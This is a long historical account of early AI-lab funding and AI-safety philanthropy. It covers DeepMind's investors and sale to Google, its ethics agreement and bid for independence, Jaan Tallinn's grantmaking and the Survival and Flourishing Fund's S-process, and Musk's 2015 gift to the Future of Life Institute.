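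Neither of Thiel's reasons concerned safety. DeepMind was short of a backer as its research was becoming more expensive, and Hassabis disliked spending time on fundraising. Both problems later made a sale more attractive.

### Tallinn and Musk

Jaan Tallinn's investment fund invested in DeepMind's second and third rounds, but not its first, and ended up with about 1 percent of the company. Tallinn himself has corrected accounts of DeepMind, which often name him alongside Thiel as one of its original funders. He had more access than such a small stake suggests, because he sat on the board as a representative of the investors.

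Musk met Hassabis at a conference in 2012 and invited him to the SpaceX factory. Over lunch in the canteen, Musk said that a colony on Mars could preserve human consciousness if a war or an asteroid destroyed civilisation on Earth. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list of threats. Walter Isaacson, Musk's biographer, wrote in Time's *The Control Key* (2023) that Musk said nothing for almost a minute, decided that Hassabis might be right, and invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor it.

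Mallaby tells the same story with a different ending. In his version, Hassabis pointed out that an AI could build its own rocket and follow people to Mars, and after a long silence Musk said that he wanted to do AI too. Isaacson portrays Musk as a worried observer, while Mallaby portrays him as a future competitor. Musk's later behaviour fits both accounts, and he may not have separated his worry about AI from his wish to build it.

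Musk said on CNBC in June 2014 that he had invested in DeepMind and Vicarious to "keep an eye on what's going on with artificial intelligence", not for the return. He thought AI might have a dangerous outcome.

The investment seems to have informed him, or at least alarmed him. Later that year he wrote in a comment for the website Edge, quoted in the *Timeline of DeepMind*, that people without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind had no idea how fast AI was improving. He thought something seriously dangerous could happen within five years, or ten at most.

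In 2017 Thiel told Maureen Dowd of Vanity Fair that one of DeepMind's investors had joked, as he left a meeting at the company, that he ought to shoot Hassabis on the spot because it was the last chance to save the human race.

A small shareholder who disliked what he learned could do little more than complain, sell his shares to someone who might worry less, or tell other people, which carried its own risk. A few weeks after his lunch with Hassabis, Musk described DeepMind to Larry Page, Google's co-founder and chief executive, at whose house he often stayed. Mallaby's book suggests that Musk's boasting about his investment may have helped prompt Google to buy the company, a sale Musk later tried to stop. Google might well have found DeepMind anyway, since it was already hiring widely in the field.

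Nosek and Thiel, by contrast, wanted DeepMind to succeed. So did more conventional backers, such as Horizons Ventures, the investment firm of the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing. Hassabis had an argument that could appeal to both kinds of investor. He hoped to gather the best AI researchers into a single team, which people sometimes compared to the Manhattan Project. With no close rival, he argued, the team could take its time over safety when its systems became dangerous. An investor who believed this could fear AGI and still want DeepMind to build it first. But the plan depended on nobody else assembling a comparable team, and DeepMind's results gave others a reason to try.

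### Vicarious

Dileep George, an engineer interested in neuroscience, and Scott Phoenix, an entrepreneur, founded Vicarious in 2010, the same year as DeepMind. They wanted to write software that worked like the neocortex, the part of the brain that handles vision, language and movement. Phoenix told the Wall Street Journal that success would mean a computer that thinks like a person but doesn't have to eat or sleep.

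Founders Fund was among Vicarious's first backers. In August 2012 the company raised $15 million in a round led by Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It raised another $40 million in March 2014 from investors including Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the actor Ashton Kutcher. Thiel, Jeff Bezos and the Skype co-founder Janus Friis also invested at various times.

These investors had different reasons. In *What Happened to the Future?* (2011), Founders Fund's manifesto, the partner Bruce Gibney made a case for building powerful AI, arguing that it would probably be among the most important and lucrative inventions in history and that the field was surprisingly short of money. In the CNBC interview, Musk presented his stake as a way to keep an eye on AI development. Facebook described Zuckerberg's investment as personal and unrelated to the company's plans.

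Moskovitz and Tuna invested in Vicarious through Good Ventures about three years before they began funding AI safety research, and they later became that field's largest funders. Their investment shows an early interest in advanced AI, but it isn't evidence that they were already worried about its risks.

Unusually, Vicarious's founders registered it as a flexible purpose corporation, a legal form that California introduced in 2012. Directors of an ordinary company risk a lawsuit if they sacrifice shareholders' profits for some other aim. Directors of a flexible purpose corporation may pursue a social purpose written into its charter, even if this reduces profits. The form protects directors who choose caution, but it doesn't require them to be cautious or give outsiders any power to intervene.

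Nobody ever had to test that protection against an AGI. In 2013 Vicarious announced software that could read CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to tell people from machines, and its researchers published the method in the journal Science in 2017. Their system needed far fewer examples than a standard neural network. But networks trained on huge amounts of data improved faster, and Vicarious turned to software for industrial robots. In 2022 Intrinsic, a robotics company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, bought Vicarious for about $100 million, less than half of what Vicarious had raised. Alphabet then owned both of the AGI companies that Thiel's firm had backed in 2010. George and some of his researchers moved to DeepMind.

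### The sale to Google

Google wanted DeepMind partly because Page had a personal interest in AI, which his father had studied as an academic. Hassabis was not keen to join a large company, but Google could offer enormous computing power and an end to fundraising.

To hurry Google along, Hassabis went to dinner at Zuckerberg's house. Zuckerberg was enthusiastic about AI and promised to make it central to Facebook. Hassabis then tested him by bringing up augmented reality and 3D printing. Zuckerberg was just as excited about those, so Hassabis concluded that Zuckerberg didn't understand how much more AI mattered. Facebook offered more money than Google, as Hassabis confirmed to Fortune, but he still chose Google.

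Musk made the third approach. *How Elon Musk lost a friend over AI* (Thier, 2023) retells Isaacson's account, in which Musk urged Hassabis not to sell and told him, "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry." In the biography, Musk and Nosek make their case over Skype from an upstairs closet at a party in Los Angeles, while trying to raise money for their own bid. Nosek had championed DeepMind inside Founders Fund and was now trying to stop Google from buying it.

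Isaacson attributes the bid to Musk's distrust of Page, who had dismissed his warnings about AI. Mallaby gives more weight to ambition and thinks Musk wanted to be the dominant industrialist of the century. Hassabis turned Musk down because AI research needed a lot of computing power, and Musk had little at the time.

Accounts conflict about which buyer promised DeepMind more autonomy, so it is hard to say whether Musk's offer would have left it freer. Musk might not have been able to pay for the research for long, especially without Thiel. The LessWrong reviewer points out that OpenAI and Anthropic later showed that an independent AI company could raise enough money, though with difficulty. Hassabis couldn't have known that in January 2014, when investors had just spent two years asking him where the product was.

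Thier puts the sale price at $500 million, but Mallaby and The Times Magazine both give £400 million ($658 million at the exchange rate of the time), so £400 million is the better figure to use. At that price, Tallinn's 1 percent was worth about £4 million. He and Musk were paid for their shares and lost any rights they had as part-owners. From then on, any check on DeepMind would have to come from its agreement with Google.

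### The ethics and safety agreement

The founders attached conditions to the sale. According to Trusted Reviews' *What is Google DeepMind?*, Google had to set up an ethics and safety board to oversee the company's work, and nobody could use DeepMind's AI for military purposes or for gathering intelligence. Suleyman pressed hardest for the board.

For five years the public knew little more than this. Then *DeepMind and Google: the battle to control artificial intelligence* (2019), Hal Hodson's article in The Economist's magazine 1843, described the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, a contract the two companies had signed before the sale. If DeepMind ever created AGI, a panel called the Ethics Board would take control of the core technology. The board's membership was secret, but one of Hodson's sources said it included all three founders. Another said the contract gave DeepMind solid legal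 backing to keep control of its most valuable and most dangerous invention.

This was an unusual agreement for Google to sign, because a company that buys another normally owns whatever its new employees invent. Google would pay for the research for years, but a panel that included the inventors would decide what happened to the most important result. Google may have thought it was giving up little, because in 2014 most people in the field thought AGI was decades away, if it was possible at all.

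The contract also had weaknesses. As Hodson described it, the board gained control only once AGI existed, so much depended on who decided whether a system qualified. A lab that improves its systems a little each year may never reach an obvious point when the contract applies. Until then, Google could use DeepMind's inventions much as it liked, and many of the dangers of AI could come from systems that nobody had yet agreed to call AGI.

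Google also kept control of the money and the computers. A panel with legal control over a program could stop Google from running it, but the researchers would need Google to keep paying for the machines if they were to keep studying the program safely.

Letting the founders sit on the board was also a problem, because the board was supposed to check their work. They knew the technology best and had asked for the safeguard, but a board of only founders and Google executives would protect the public only as far as its members wanted to. DeepMind needed outsiders, and it was hard to find any who were both well informed and impartial.

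### The meeting at SpaceX

The board met in August 2015 at SpaceX's headquarters near Los Angeles. Musk hosted the meeting, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, also attended. DeepMind's founders described their plans.

Musk was in some ways an obvious choice. He had invested his own money in DeepMind, he voiced his worries about AI more publicly than almost any other businessman, and he was rich enough not to be afraid of Google. He was still bitter that Hassabis had rejected his bid. According to Mallaby, Musk called Hassabis an evil genius, citing Hassabis's past work on the computer game Evil Genius as evidence.

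By the time of the meeting, Musk had begun discussing a rival laboratory with Sam Altman, who ran the startup investor Y Combinator. They announced it in December as OpenAI, with Hoffman among the backers. Hassabis was furious. Mallaby writes that Musk and Hoffman sat through the meeting and then "used what they had heard to double-cross him".

That is DeepMind's side of the story. Mallaby had far more time with Hassabis than with anyone at OpenAI, and he didn't interview Altman. The meeting can't have given Musk the idea of a competitor, since his discussions with Altman had started before it. It probably did show him how far ahead DeepMind was, which would have made a competitor seem more urgent. Hoffman also doesn't seem to have been an enemy, since he later offered DeepMind a fortune.

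The meeting was supposed to begin regular outside oversight, but it did not. Anyone who understood AGI well enough to oversee DeepMind, and had enough money and standing to defy Google, was also well placed to start a competitor. DeepMind could have chosen academics without that money and standing, but they would have had less influence over Google.

OpenAI's arrival also weakened the case for the original safeguard. Hassabis had hoped that one team would reach AGI with nobody close behind. Such a team would lose little if a board asked it to wait a year. But if a competitor is six months behind, a year's delay puts the competitor ahead, and the board has to decide whether the competitor is more dangerous than the system it is worried about.

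### Project Mario

DeepMind's founders now looked for a way to put the company itself beyond Google's control. In 2015 Google had reorganised under a new parent company, Alphabet, and its more experimental businesses had become separate companies alongside Google. This suggested that DeepMind might also become separate. The founders' attempt to negotiate independence was code-named Project Mario. Mallaby gave it a chapter, which he says Hassabis did not like.

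A May 2021 Wall Street Journal story, excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*, reported that DeepMind's founders had considered a legal structure that nonprofit groups use, because they thought no single corporation should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. In 2017 they told staff at a company retreat in Scotland that DeepMind planned to separate from Google.

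The proposal for an independent DeepMind went much further than the 2014 agreement, under which the Ethics Board would have taken charge only of AGI, at some future date, inside a company that Google owned. An independent DeepMind would have had its own directors, with power over budgets, hiring and the release of new systems long before anyone had to decide whether something was AGI.

Hoffman pledged $1 billion to the plan, many times more than anything the early investors had put in. The money would have gone to an organisation designed to limit its owners' power. He had already helped to fund OpenAI, DeepMind's main rival. The two commitments are easier to reconcile if he wanted to prevent any one company from controlling AGI, since a separate DeepMind and a strong OpenAI would both have served that aim.

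DeepMind lost £470 million in 2018, or about $630 million. At that rate, the $1 billion pledge would have covered a little over a year and a half of losses. Most of the company's revenue came from selling services to other parts of Alphabet, and an independent DeepMind might have lost some of it. Mallaby said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Google had come to spend nearly $1 billion a year on research in London. To survive without Google, DeepMind would have needed several more donors like Hoffman or a product that made a lot of money.

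Google owned DeepMind, its inventions and the computers it ran on, and had no obligation to sell. The founders' main leverage was that they and their best researchers might leave, and Hoffman's money made that threat more believable. But leaving would have meant abandoning years of work and starting again behind both Google and OpenAI.

Page and his co-founder Sergey Brin, who had shared Hassabis's sense of what AI could become, were also becoming less involved in running Google. Hassabis had to deal more with Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive from 2015, and Mallaby describes considerable tension between them around 2017. Meanwhile, DeepMind was becoming more valuable, which gave Google more reason to keep it. Its program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go in 2016, and by 2020 another of its systems could accurately predict the shapes of proteins.

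Google called off the talks, and Hassabis told the staff in April 2021. He said that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work, though in 2014 the founders had wanted a board that could restrain Google.

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Hassabis told Mallaby that this was wartime. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as an attempt to keep from falling behind. Hassabis led the combined unit, which gave him more researchers and computing power than he had ever had and made his work central to Google's business.

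The condition on military work also weakened. In May 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter asking Google to drop its contracts with military organisations. In February 2025 Google revised its public AI principles, removing a pledge not to build AI for weapons. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which argued that democracies should lead in developing AI.

Suleyman had left by then and was running Microsoft's consumer AI business. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become Google DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

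## Jaan Tallinn's grants and the research centres he helped to found

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build the file-sharing program Kazaa and then Skype, has influenced AI safety mostly through his gifts. He owned only about 1 percent of DeepMind when Google bought it. He co-founded a research centre at Cambridge, supported another at Oxford, and gave away $51 million in 2024 alone. Since 2019 he has used panels of advisers and an algorithm to divide up much of the money.

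### Four hours at the airport

Tallinn was sceptical about the danger of AI at first. According to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, he changed his mind after talking to Yudkowsky for four hours at a San Francisco airport restaurant in March 2009. In *He’s worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, Kahn (2020) wrote instead that investing in DeepMind first made Tallinn worry. That can't be right if the 2009 date is correct, because DeepMind didn't exist until 2010.

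Few donors check a charity's central claim as carefully as Tallinn did. He searched for a rebuttal and found none, but he was looking where he was unlikely to find a good critic. In *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*, Tallinn (2025) recalled that when he became interested, almost everyone who knew anything about AI safety was in the Bay Area, apart from a few people at Oxford. Most of them had studied the argument because they found it convincing.

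The search also influenced where his money went. When a reader asked him in 2025 why a European gave so much in the United States, he answered that there were more options there and that he had initially found his collaborators in the Bay Area. He met Dario Amodei through the institute and later invested in Amodei's company, Anthropic.

### Cambridge

In 2011 Tallinn shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Huw Price, a philosopher about to take up a chair at Cambridge. Tallinn said he thought he was more likely to die from an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease. Price introduced him to Martin Rees, and in 2012 the three men founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Tallinn reportedly gave about $200,000 to start it.

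The centre studies engineered diseases, climate change and nuclear war as well as AI. Its broad scope made it easier for a university to accept than an institute devoted to runaway AI, and Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, made it more respectable. In 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a conventional British research funder, gave £10 million for a related Cambridge centre on the future of intelligence, with Price as its director. Tallinn's much smaller gift had helped bring together the people who won that grant, although by then Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had made the subject far easier to fund.

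### Oxford

Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute was older than the centres Tallinn helped to found. Bostrom started it in 2005 with money from James Martin, a British author and computing consultant. Martin had given the university about $100 million for a school to study the problems of the coming century. The institute was one of the school's first projects and received only a small part of the gift.

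The institute later drew on many other sources. The European Research Council, the Leverhulme Trust and the insurance company Amlin paid for research, and Elon Musk also gave funding. Kahn called Tallinn a prominent donor to the institute but gave no figure for his gifts. Open Philanthropy made the largest offer in 2018, when it recommended up to about £13.4 million over three years. Much of that money depended on the institute hiring enough suitable people.

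The institute belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which in 2020 stopped it from recruiting or raising money. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Its donors still supported it and could pay for researchers, but they had no say over whether the university would employ them.

Some of the institute's work continued elsewhere, partly with Tallinn's help. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which had begun inside the institute and left in 2021, was due $756,000 from his 2025 grant round. The round's advisers recommended $60,000 for Bostrom's new organisation, the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, which had already received an early award of $80,000.

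### From personal gifts to a fund

At first Tallinn chose recipients himself. He gave to the Singularity Institute, helped to found the Future of Life Institute in Massachusetts, and sometimes gave money to companies. Kahn also listed him as an early backer of OpenAI. However, Semafor, which interviewed Tallinn, reported that he offered to pay for OpenAI's safety research but in the end contributed no money.

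One of Tallinn's stranger gifts went to Faculty, a London company that builds machine-learning systems for businesses and governments. His investment firm owned just under 9 percent of the company. He gave it 350 units of the cryptocurrency Ether in January 2018 and 50 Bitcoins in March 2020, worth about $750,000 in total when he gave them, and asked for no new shares in return. He told Kahn that he kept most of his wealth in cryptocurrency, and that selling it first would have left less to give after capital gains tax.

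Faculty used the money to hire specialists who worked on making AI fair, private, robust and explainable. These are mostly problems with present-day systems, but Tallinn thought that methods for explaining a medical program's decisions might one day help people understand what a smarter-than-human system intended. The reasoning is plausible, though it would also justify funding a lot of ordinary commercial research. As a shareholder, Tallinn also stood to benefit a little from anything that improved the company.

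From 2017 Tallinn gave partly through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit started by the mathematician Andrew Critch. BERI hired programmers and bought equipment for university research groups working on existential risk, because universities can take months to do so. It also passed on Tallinn's grants. In 2019 it used about $2 million of his money to start the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which took over most of the grantmaking. BERI still receives grants on behalf of small projects that have no charity of their own.

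The fund grew quickly. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, its first round, at the end of 2019, distributed $2.01 million. Its two rounds in 2021 distributed $19.4 million, and its two in 2023 distributed $42.3 million, including $9.6 million organised by a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants. Other donors took part in some rounds, so not all of this money was Tallinn's.

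### The S-process

A wealthy donor usually hires staff or sets up a foundation, gives them a general direction and leaves the details to them. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* contrasts this with Tallinn's method, the s-process, in which several advisers each work out what they would do with every possible budget and then compete to convince the donor. Tallinn designed it with Critch and Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) explains in *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations* that the "S" stands for "simulation", because the advisers and donors use an app to try out different ways of dividing the money before they commit to one.

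The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes as Zvi, was one of these advisers in 2021 and 2024. In *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, Zvi (2024) described the application process. An organisation's application goes to a group of "speculation granters". Each can give money immediately, since some projects can't wait for the full round. An applicant that gets at least $10,000 this way is guaranteed a place in the round.

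Tallinn picks the advisers who evaluate the applications, called "recommenders". There were six in the early rounds, and there have been twelve since 2024. They read applications, interview some applicants and hold three or four meetings of about three hours each. Each recommender draws a curve for each applicant, rather than voting or proposing a grant size directly. The curve shows how valuable the next dollar would be after the applicant has received any given amount. It normally slopes downwards, because an organisation pays for its most important work first.

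Tallinn then decides how much money each recommender controls. The algorithm takes the recommenders in turn, each time giving $1,000 of that recommender's money to the applicant he or she most values funding, given what applicants have already received. It stops when the money runs out, or when a recommender sees nothing left worth funding. Any speculation grant counts towards the final amount. Recommenders also judge the speculation grants, and a granter who chose well gets money back to use again.

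Suppose two recommenders, Ana and Ben, have $150,000 each, and a laboratory, a policy group and a summer school have applied. The scores below are for the first dollar each applicant receives. Each score falls by one point for every $20,000 the applicant receives, whoever it comes from, until it reaches zero.

| Applicant | Ana's score | Ben's score | Final grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 10 | 6 | $125,000 |
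| Policy group | 5 | 0 | $25,000 |
| Summer school | 0 | 8 | $150,000 |

Ana's money goes to the laboratory first, and Ben's goes to the summer school. After Ana and Ben have each had 100 turns, the laboratory and the summer school have $100,000 apiece. Ana's score for the laboratory has dropped from 10 to 5, the same as her score for the policy group, so the algorithm splits her last $50,000 equally between those two. Ben's score for the summer school has dropped to 3, but his score for the laboratory has dropped from 6 to 1 because Ana has been funding it, so his last $50,000 also goes to the summer school.

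Ben thinks the laboratory is good but gives it nothing, because Ana's support for it frees his money for the summer school, which only he values. If his $150,000 were the only money available, he would give $55,000 to the laboratory and $95,000 to the summer school. If Tallinn trusted Ana more and gave her $200,000 and Ben $100,000, the laboratory would get $150,000, the policy group $50,000 and the summer school $100,000.

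The method favours applicants with one enthusiastic supporter over those that everyone mildly likes, which suits a donor who wants to fund unusual ideas that a committee would reject. If the algorithm had averaged Ana's and Ben's scores before dividing the $300,000, the summer school would have received about $107,000 instead of $150,000. Ben also can't stop Ana from funding the policy group unless he persuades her during the meetings. His zero might mean that he thinks the group is useless or that it would do serious harm, and the algorithm treats both the same way.

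The fund has since added a thirteenth, artificial recommender, which uses the average of all the real recommenders' curves. It accounted for $3.58 million of the $34.33 million recommended in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Tallinn can also adjust the results at the end, and he has the final say over every grant.

### A pledge in Ether

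In 2020 Tallinn published a short post, *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*, committing to a minimum level of giving for the five years to 2024. According to his yearly reports, the minimum for each year was 20,000 times the lowest price of one Ether that year. He counted only "endpoint grants", meaning money for organisations that would use it themselves rather than pass it on.

Because the formula uses the lowest price, 20,000 Ether would always have covered the year's commitment, whenever he sold it. A fixed promise in dollars could have become hard to meet after a crash, since so much of his wealth was in cryptocurrency. The formula moved more of that risk to the charities, because the minimum would have fallen by nine tenths if Ether had lost nine tenths of its value.

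| Year | Lowest price of Ether | Minimum he had promised | What he gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $718.11 | $14.4 million | $22 million |
| 2022 | $993.64 | $19.9 million | $23 million |
| 2023 | $1,190.03 | $23.8 million | $44 million |
| 2024 | $2,100.00 | $42 million | $51 million |

He gave about $140 million over these four years, having promised about $100 million. The 2021 figure may be slightly too high, because it included $1.9 million for organisations that make their own grants, and he noted in *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* that some of this perhaps shouldn't count. Even without that money he was well above the minimum. In 2022 he exceeded it by only about $3 million, according to *Jaan Tallinn's 2022 Philanthropy Overview*.

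He kept giving after the pledge ended. In the first quarter of 2025 he made more than $4 million in new endpoint grants and promised at least $10 million for that year's round of the fund. The fund eventually recommended $34.33 million in grants for the round, with him as the only donor. JuanGarcia (2025), in *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, calculated that 86 percent of this went to work on AI and about 7 percent to preventing biological disasters. For 2026 the fund planned to distribute another $20 million to $40 million.

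A reader asked Tallinn whether he had a plan to give the rest away before advanced AI arrived. He said he had none. He was very unsure when it would arrive, and even if he knew money would stop mattering in two years, it wasn't obvious to him what to spend it on.

### Insiders and outsiders

In 2021 Zvi had more money to recommend than good places to put it. By 2024 the number of applications had more than doubled, and most organisations wanted to grow. He had well over 100 to judge, and about $1 million depended on his decisions alone. He read most applications once and gave even the promising ones little more than a phone call of 30 to 60 minutes.

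He was most confident when somebody he trusted worked on a project or vouched for it, or when he could check an impressive result himself. He admitted that this favoured insiders. He tried to correct for it but doubted he had done enough, and he apologised to outsiders whose projects he might have funded with more time. This bias is hard to avoid when people with other jobs have to judge so many applications. Tallinn makes it worse if he chooses recommenders from the same circle as the applicants.

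The Survival and Flourishing Fund has responded mainly by bringing in different recommenders. In 2024 it added two tracks of three recommenders each, one to give more weight to freedom and the other to fairness. The *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* introduced separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, each with its own specialists, with the stated aim of reaching projects that earlier rounds might not have supported.

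In 2025 the fund expected its freedom and fairness tracks to recommend $2 million to $4 million each. The freedom recommenders ended up with $13.99 million and the fairness recommenders with $1.8 million. But only $1.11 million of the round went to applications concerned with freedom and not fairness, while $18.91 million went to applications concerned with neither. Tallinn evidently liked what the freedom recommenders proposed, and much of it was AI safety work of the kind he already funded. Zvi, who sat on the freedom track in 2024 and 2025, found in 2024 that few applications made a strong case about freedom.

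The fund also encourages applicants to look for money elsewhere. Since 2025 they have been able to take some or all of their grant as a matching pledge, which Tallinn pays only if other people donate too. He said he introduced this because the fund's money was becoming "ridiculously contested". Applicants that accept such a pledge get a better score from the algorithm, since each dollar from Tallinn also brings in money from someone else. This helps organisations that already know other donors, so it may do little for outsiders.

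### Conflicts of interest

The people who know the most about AI safety organisations often work for one. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, the chief executive and president of MIRI, were recommenders on the main track in 2025, and MIRI was recommended for $1,607,000 in the same round. The fund requires recommenders to declare conflicts of interest. Under the 2021 round's rules, a recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but couldn't join the discussion of it or give it any money.

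The published figures suggest that Bourgon and Soares did not steer money to their own employer. MIRI received only $46,000 from the main track and $1,561,000 from the freedom track, on which neither of them sat. Most of the total was a matching pledge, which MIRI could collect only by raising money from other donors. But a ban on funding one's own employer can't remove subtler pressures. A recommender may hesitate to criticise a colleague's organisation, or may need that colleague's support in a later round. Three of the twelve recommenders in 2025 chose to stay anonymous, which lets them speak more freely but stops outsiders from checking their connections.

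Habryka helped to design the process and also ran one of its larger recipients, Lightcone Infrastructure, which was due $1,311,000 from it in 2025. He was not among the recommenders who made their names public that year. His two roles show how few people the field had to draw on.

The problem arose more directly in 2026, when the company that runs the fund, Survival and Flourishing Corp, asked nine organisations it had funded or worked with to review 30 to 35 proposed grants. The four that agreed to be named include the Center for AI Safety and FAR AI, which were due $289,000 and $919,000 in the previous round. The reviewers know the subject well, but they may compete with the applicants for money, staff and attention.

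The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) gives the company's reasons. The company takes responsibility for the effects of the grants it arranges and may refuse to arrange one it thinks too risky, so it wanted advice on the disputed cases. The panel can't approve or block anything. Recommenders had at first heard that it could, and the chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, took responsibility for the mistake. The company usually tells recommenders how many panel members were for and against a grant, but only its staff and the donors see who said what, so an applicant can't tell whether a competitor advised against its grant.

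### Complaints from inside the 2026 round

*SFF is very suboptimal*, written by a recommender during the 2026 round, is the most detailed criticism of how the process works in practice. The fund had told recommenders to expect about 30 hours of work, but the required tasks alone took the author much longer. The applications were so long and numerous that he thought he had read none in full. The software had many bugs and sometimes lost his changes. Applicants waited five months for a decision, and nobody had the job of following an organisation from one year to the next.

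He also doubted that the curves always showed what people believed. One experienced recommender had drawn curves in which no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million. When he questioned this, the recommender changed some of them. A foundation officer who wanted to give an organisation $2 million could simply propose it, but in this process a mistake in drawing a curve can reduce the grant without anyone noticing.

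Ashkie replied in the comments that recommenders had to skim about 200 applications but form opinions on only 50, and that speculation granters had approved more than $8 million in April and May for projects that needed money quickly. He argued that a shorter form would attract careless applications that took attention away from good ones. He found four of the author's notes that had been shortened or changed back, and offered to restore them. He also admitted that the company's software was not consistently good enough. He answered some of the complaints about speed and workload, but did not address the risk of badly drawn curves. Another recommender from the same round endorsed the criticism, and said the fund had suggested waiting until September before writing about a further concern.

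The fund has fixed at least one fault in the curves. Recommenders used to enter the value of an applicant's first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how the curve bent between those points. With a straight line, an applicant that could use $500,000 kept 80 percent of its starting score after receiving $100,000, while one that could use only $100,000 had dropped to zero. Asking for more therefore made even the first $100,000 easier to get. By 2024 recommenders could build a curve from several straight pieces that gave a high value to the first $100,000 and almost none to the rest. Zvi thought that asking for more still helped on average, but less than before, and with at least one recommender it backfired.

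Despite his complaints, the fund's 2026 critic thought it did far more good than harm. He guessed its grants achieved more than half of what a better system could with the same money. Habryka was about to launch a new version of the S-process, and the critic hoped the fund's donors would switch to it if it worked better.

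## Elon Musk's 2015 gift to the Future of Life Institute

In January 2015 Elon Musk promised $10 million for research on keeping AI safe to the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit run mostly by volunteers. The institute used the money to hold a grant competition for researchers at universities and nonprofits. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) lists the budgets of MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million a year each, so Musk could have funded both for five years with the same amount.

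Max Tegmark, a cosmologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded the Future of Life Institute in March 2014 with the physicist Anthony Aguirre, the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and Viktoriya Krakovna, who later joined DeepMind. Besides AI, they were concerned about nuclear weapons and biotechnology. Tallinn alone paid for the institute's first big conference. The institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) also thanks Matt Wage, Nisan Stiennon, Jacob Trefethen and the writer Sam Harris as early donors.

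### The conference in Puerto Rico

People who worried about losing control of AI had mostly talked among themselves, and so had the people building it. The institute brought 79 people from both groups to San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015, along with economists and lawyers, and asked them to work out what research would help. The organising committee included all three of DeepMind's founders, Peter Norvig of Google, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who wrote the standard AI textbook with Norvig.

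The organisers barred reporters, kept the meeting secret until it was over, and asked participants not to repeat anyone's remarks without permission. This let computer scientists discuss human extinction without the press reporting what they said.

The programme, which the institute published in *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), began with less controversial subjects, such as AI's effect on jobs. On the Sunday morning, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dileep George of Vicarious, two companies Musk had invested in, spoke about how and when someone might create human-level AI. At that afternoon's session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", Musk, Tallinn and Nick Bostrom gave talks, and the panel included Eliezer Yudkowsky, Shane Legg and Vernor Vinge.

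Nate Soares of MIRI later called the conference a turning point when academics began to take the risk seriously, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Life Institute*. He was not a neutral judge, since MIRI had wanted this for years, but the list of signatories to the open letter that followed supports his claim.

### The open letter and Musk's reasons

The letter was mild, with no mention of extinction or superintelligence and no call for anyone to slow down. Its signatories wrote that AI was progressing steadily and could bring huge benefits, perhaps including an end to disease and poverty. They recommended research on making AI "robust and beneficial" as well as more capable, and summed up the aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They attached a list of research topics.

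More than 8,600 people had signed *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) by the end of that year. They included Yudkowsky, DeepMind's founders, and the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, also signed, though he has often dismissed fears of an AI takeover. The signatures show that AI researchers had come to regard safety as a respectable subject, but not how many of them expected a catastrophe.

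Musk announced his gift on 15 January and gave the letter as his reason. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said, adding that he agreed with them (Siegel, 2015, *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*). He said in a video that much more money should probably go to AI safety (Business Insider, 2015).

Musk had been warning people about AI for some time, so the researchers can't have been what first worried him. The letter may have reassured him that serious scientists would do the work. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports his testimony in his lawsuit against OpenAI in April 2026, when he recalled talking about AI safety to "anyone and everyone" and meeting President Obama in 2015 to warn him. By the end of 2015, Musk was also helping to start OpenAI.

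### How the institute chose 37 projects

The institute published its call for proposals on 22 January, one week after the announcement. The call was blunter than the letter, stating that creating human-level or superhuman AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. The institute offered about $6 million of Musk's money for projects of up to three years, and excluded work meant to make AI more capable. The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) projected that about half the money would go to computer science and the rest to policy, law, ethics, economics and education.

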